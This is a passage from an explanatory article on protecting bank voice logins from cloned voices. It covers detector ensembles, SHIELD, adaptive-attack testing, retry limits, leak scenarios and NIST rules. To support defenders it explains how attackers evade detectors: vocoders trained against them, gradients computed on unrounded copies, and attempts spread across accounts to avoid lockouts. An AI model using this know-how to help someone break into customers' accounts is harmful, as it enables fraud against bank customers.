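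Some of this work can be automated. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that their company, Resemble AI, runs continuously against its own production detector. The program searches for sequences of everyday changes, such as compression and added noise, that make the detector misclassify a clip while keeping the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company uses the successful sequences to retrain the detector.

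### Adding more checks

An operator can require each clip to pass several detectors. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of synthetic clips. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of synthetic clips pass all three, but if they all miss the same clips, 10% do. Using all three may also reject more real callers, up to 6% if each detector rejects 2%.

Attackers can make the detectors in an ensemble fail on the same speech. When Cui and colleagues trained a vocoder against RawNet2, the error rates of two other detectors also rose, and training against two detectors at once worked too. An ensemble is more promising if its members use different input features, since Deng and colleagues found that attacks made with spectral detectors never fooled a sound-wave detector. Including a self-supervised detector may also help, since combining one with a verifier helped a system resist the *Malafide*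 filters.

A detector can also look for traces of the attack itself. *SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) defends against attackers who pass a finished fake through a neural network trained to disguise it. The system passes every incoming clip through a similar network and compares the output with the original clip. A real recording should gain traces of artificial processing, while a disguised fake already has such traces and should change less. A classifier learns to tell the two patterns apart.

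The researchers first attacked seven existing detectors, using three different disguising networks. The table shows the average accuracies.

| Dataset | Existing detectors, no attack | Existing detectors, under attack | SHIELD, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 95.5% | 49–70% | 98–99% |
| In-the-Wild | 99.4% | 35–45% | 99% |
| HalfTruth | 98.4% | 28–77% | 99–100% |

SHIELD did about as well when its network had a different design from the attacker's. But the attackers trained their networks against ordinary detectors, not SHIELD. Someone who knew how SHIELD works could train a disguising network to produce the pattern its classifier associates with real speech. The classifier learned to separate real clips from disguised ones, and the reported results do not include ordinary fakes, so a bank would still need another detector for those.

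*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies alterations that still work when played through a loudspeaker. Its dataset contains 628,000 altered clips, totalling 800 hours, made using four attack methods, eight speaker verifiers and several playback and recording devices. Simulating playback while computing an alteration raised the attack success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least a third of such attacks worked after playback.

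To catch these clips without relying on examples of known attacks, the researchers trained a model only on real speech and had it flag anything that did not fit. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, which was 8.6 percentage points lower than the baseline's but still high for a bank. Kamel and colleagues cite about 11,000 voice identification calls a day at the Bank of Ireland. At that volume, the model would wrongly flag more than 1,200 genuine callers every day.

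These alterations targeted speaker verifiers, so the result may not hold for clips altered to fool a synthetic-speech detector. A fixed collection of clips also can't show how well the model would work against attackers who adapt to it. Looking for alterations doesn't help against an attacker who rewords the text or retrains the vocoder instead of altering the recording.

An operator could also secretly choose one of several detectors at random for each call. The attacker can't tailor a clip to the detector that will check it, but can still optimise the clip against the whole set. Random selection also makes retrying more useful. If a clip passes three of ten detectors and the system draws a new one for every call, the chance of at least one success in three calls is 66%. Assigning each account a fixed detector would prevent that, but the clip would then pass every time on about 30% of accounts.

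### New weights and fewer answers

After a leak, the operator can retrain the detector with new random starting values. The stolen copy will then no longer match the detector exactly, but it will still be very similar because both have the same architecture and training data. In *TransferBreaker*, changing only the random seed made attacks less effective. Also changing the input features and some of the training data should make the stolen copy even less useful. An operator could keep such a replacement ready, since designing and testing one after a leak would take time.

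A login system should also return only its final decision, without scores or any indication of whether the detector or the verifier caused a refusal. Scores can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights. An attacker can still learn from yes/no answers but usually needs many of them, and Kamel and colleagues note that large numbers of queries make an attack easier to catch through monitoring and rate limits.

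For the biometrics it permits, NIST allows at most five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has spoof detection that meets NIST's requirements. After that, the system must delay each new attempt by at least 30 seconds. It must disable the biometric after 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with spoof detection. Operators may set lower limits.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in under a limit of five attempts, 18% under a limit of ten and 87% under a limit of 100. The rewording program TAPAS needed about 60 queries per sentence, so a limit of 100 would not necessarily stop it.

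Limiting attempts per account doesn't stop an attacker who spreads them across many accounts. At a 2% success rate, one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would open about 20 without triggering a lockout. The operator therefore also has to look for patterns across accounts, such as a sudden rise in clips that score just below the threshold.

### Why a defence has to face an adaptive attacker

A defence that stops one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Suppose a developer rounds a detector's scores to the nearest whole number before using them. Most small changes to the sound now leave the score exactly the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it fails. But the detector is no harder to fool, because an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient on an unrounded copy and use the resulting clip against the real system.

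*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Only the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and do, restricts the attack. If developers change the defence after a test, they have to test it again against an attacker who knows about the change.

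The paper also recommends measuring success by the best attack on each input, rather than by the single attack that works best overall. Suppose one attack gets 50 of 100 clips past a detector, and a second attack gets the other 50 past it. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker with a private copy of the detector could try both on every clip and get all 100 through.

A defence can pass an adaptive test because the test was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the defences' inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that such tests can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. A continuous automatic search like Resemble AI's is therefore useful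 for finding known kinds of weakness, but it doesn't replace a skilled tester who tries to break the particular system.

An adaptive attacker who knows only that a bank uses SHIELD could build a similar system and practise on it, without needing the weights. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of image classifiers, tested nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, partly to see whether defences that fail against attackers with full knowledge still work against weaker ones. A bank needs to know how its voice detector performs against both weak and strong attackers, because its likely attackers range from people who download a voice cloner to someone with a stolen copy of the model.

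### A test for each level of knowledge

An operator can test how a detector would perform after different leaks by giving the same task to several teams of testers who know different amounts about the detector. The operator first freezes the detector and uses recordings made over the bank's phone lines or app to set a threshold, such as one that rejects 5% of real callers.

The teams differ only in what they know, and each may adapt its attack to that knowledge. The table lists what each team receives and gives invented false acceptance rates for two detectors, A and B.

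| What the testers have besides public models and data | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 4% |
| Accept/reject answers, up to the real retry limit | 3% | 4% |
| Architecture, including input features | 4% | 5% |
| Architecture and training data | 15% | 6% |
| Architecture, training data and the previous version's weights | 25% | 7% |
| A complete copy, including current weights and defences | 40% | 8% |

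The operator should measure what share of clips pass the detector alone and what share pass the complete login, using both digital files and sound sent over the phone.

Even if the detector rejects all 300 independent clips in a test, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 1%, and showing that it is lower takes more clips. Clips from one retrained synthesiser are not independent, because they may all share whatever property lets them pass, so the operator also needs to test several synthesisers and several training runs of each.

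### Choosing between two detectors

Detector A is better while it stays secret, and detector B is better if a complete copy leaks. If *p* is the share of attacks that come from someone with such a copy, and all other attackers know nothing about the detector, the average false acceptance rates in percent are:

A: 2 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 2 + 38*p*

B: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 8 × *p* = 4 + 4*p*

The two are equal when 34*p* = 2, so B is better when *p*, the chance that an attacker has a copy, exceeds about 6%.

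| Share of attacks made with a complete copy | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 11.5% | 5.0% |

If only the architecture might leak, A is better however likely the leak is, because it accepts 4% of fakes when its architecture is known and B accepts 5%. If the training data might leak too, B is better once the probability of a leak exceeds about 18%.

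The choice between A and B depends on the share of attacks made with a copy of the detector, which can differ from the chance of a leak. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a leak each year, and the bank would take three months to notice it and install a completely different detector. Attackers would then have a useful copy about 5% of the time on average, so A would be slightly better. But a leak may attract attackers. If a copy is in circulation only 1% of the time, but attacks are ten times as frequent during that time, about 9% of all attacks are made with a copy, and B is better.

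At a 5% chance of a leak, A has the lower average, but a bank that chooses it accepts a small risk of letting through 40% of fakes for weeks. A bank that couldn't absorb such losses might reasonably prefer B even when the chance of a leak is below the break-even figure.

### Controls outside the detector

A voice login lacks a secret key, but a second factor can supply one. For example, the customer's phone can hold a cryptographic key and use it to approve each login. An attacker who knows exactly how this works still can't forge the approval without the key. Suppose 40% of cloned voices pass the voice checks after a leak, and the attacker controls the customer's phone in 1% of cases. If the two are unrelated, only 0.4% of attacks succeed.

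Failures of separate security checks may well be related, because a fraudster who can talk a customer into revealing one thing can often get another. NIST does not count codes that customers type in by hand as resistant to phishing, since a fraudster can trick a customer into revealing the code and immediately pass it on. It also restricts the use of the public telephone network for sending codes. A key that works only with the bank's real website or app is safer.

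The 2025 edition of NIST's guidelines for US federal agencies goes further and states that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". NIST published it after a process that took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 public comments. Private banks don't have to follow the guidelines, but the guidelines are a strong official judgement against voice login.

NIST requires even the biometrics it permits to be used with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. This is partly because the usual accuracy figure, the rate at which a system mistakes one person for another, does not account for deliberate impersonation. A system can meet NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 and still be easy to fool with a good imitation.

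The guidelines also cover digital injection. If the comparison happens on a central server, the operator has to authenticate the sensor or the customer's device before it captures the sample, and protect its connection to the server. A bank that did this for voice would make it much harder to submit a prepared sound file, which is how most attacks in the research literature reach a detector. The attacker might then have to play the clip aloud, which often makes finely tuned alterations fail. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, certification under the new guidelines includes criteria for detecting injection attacks.

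NIST prefers biometric comparison to happen on the customer's device, because an attack on a central server can affect many more people. But a detector that runs on customers' devices is easier to extract and study. An operator who follows NIST's advice therefore needs a detector that performs well even when attackers know its design.

European regulators have also questioned whether voice alone counts as strong authentication for payments, and Kamel and colleagues see this pressure driving a shift towards multi-factor login. They add that when voice systems lock out genuine customers, banks usually fall back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with an employee. If the fallback is weaker than the voice check, an attacker can fail the check and attack the fallback instead of fooling the detector.
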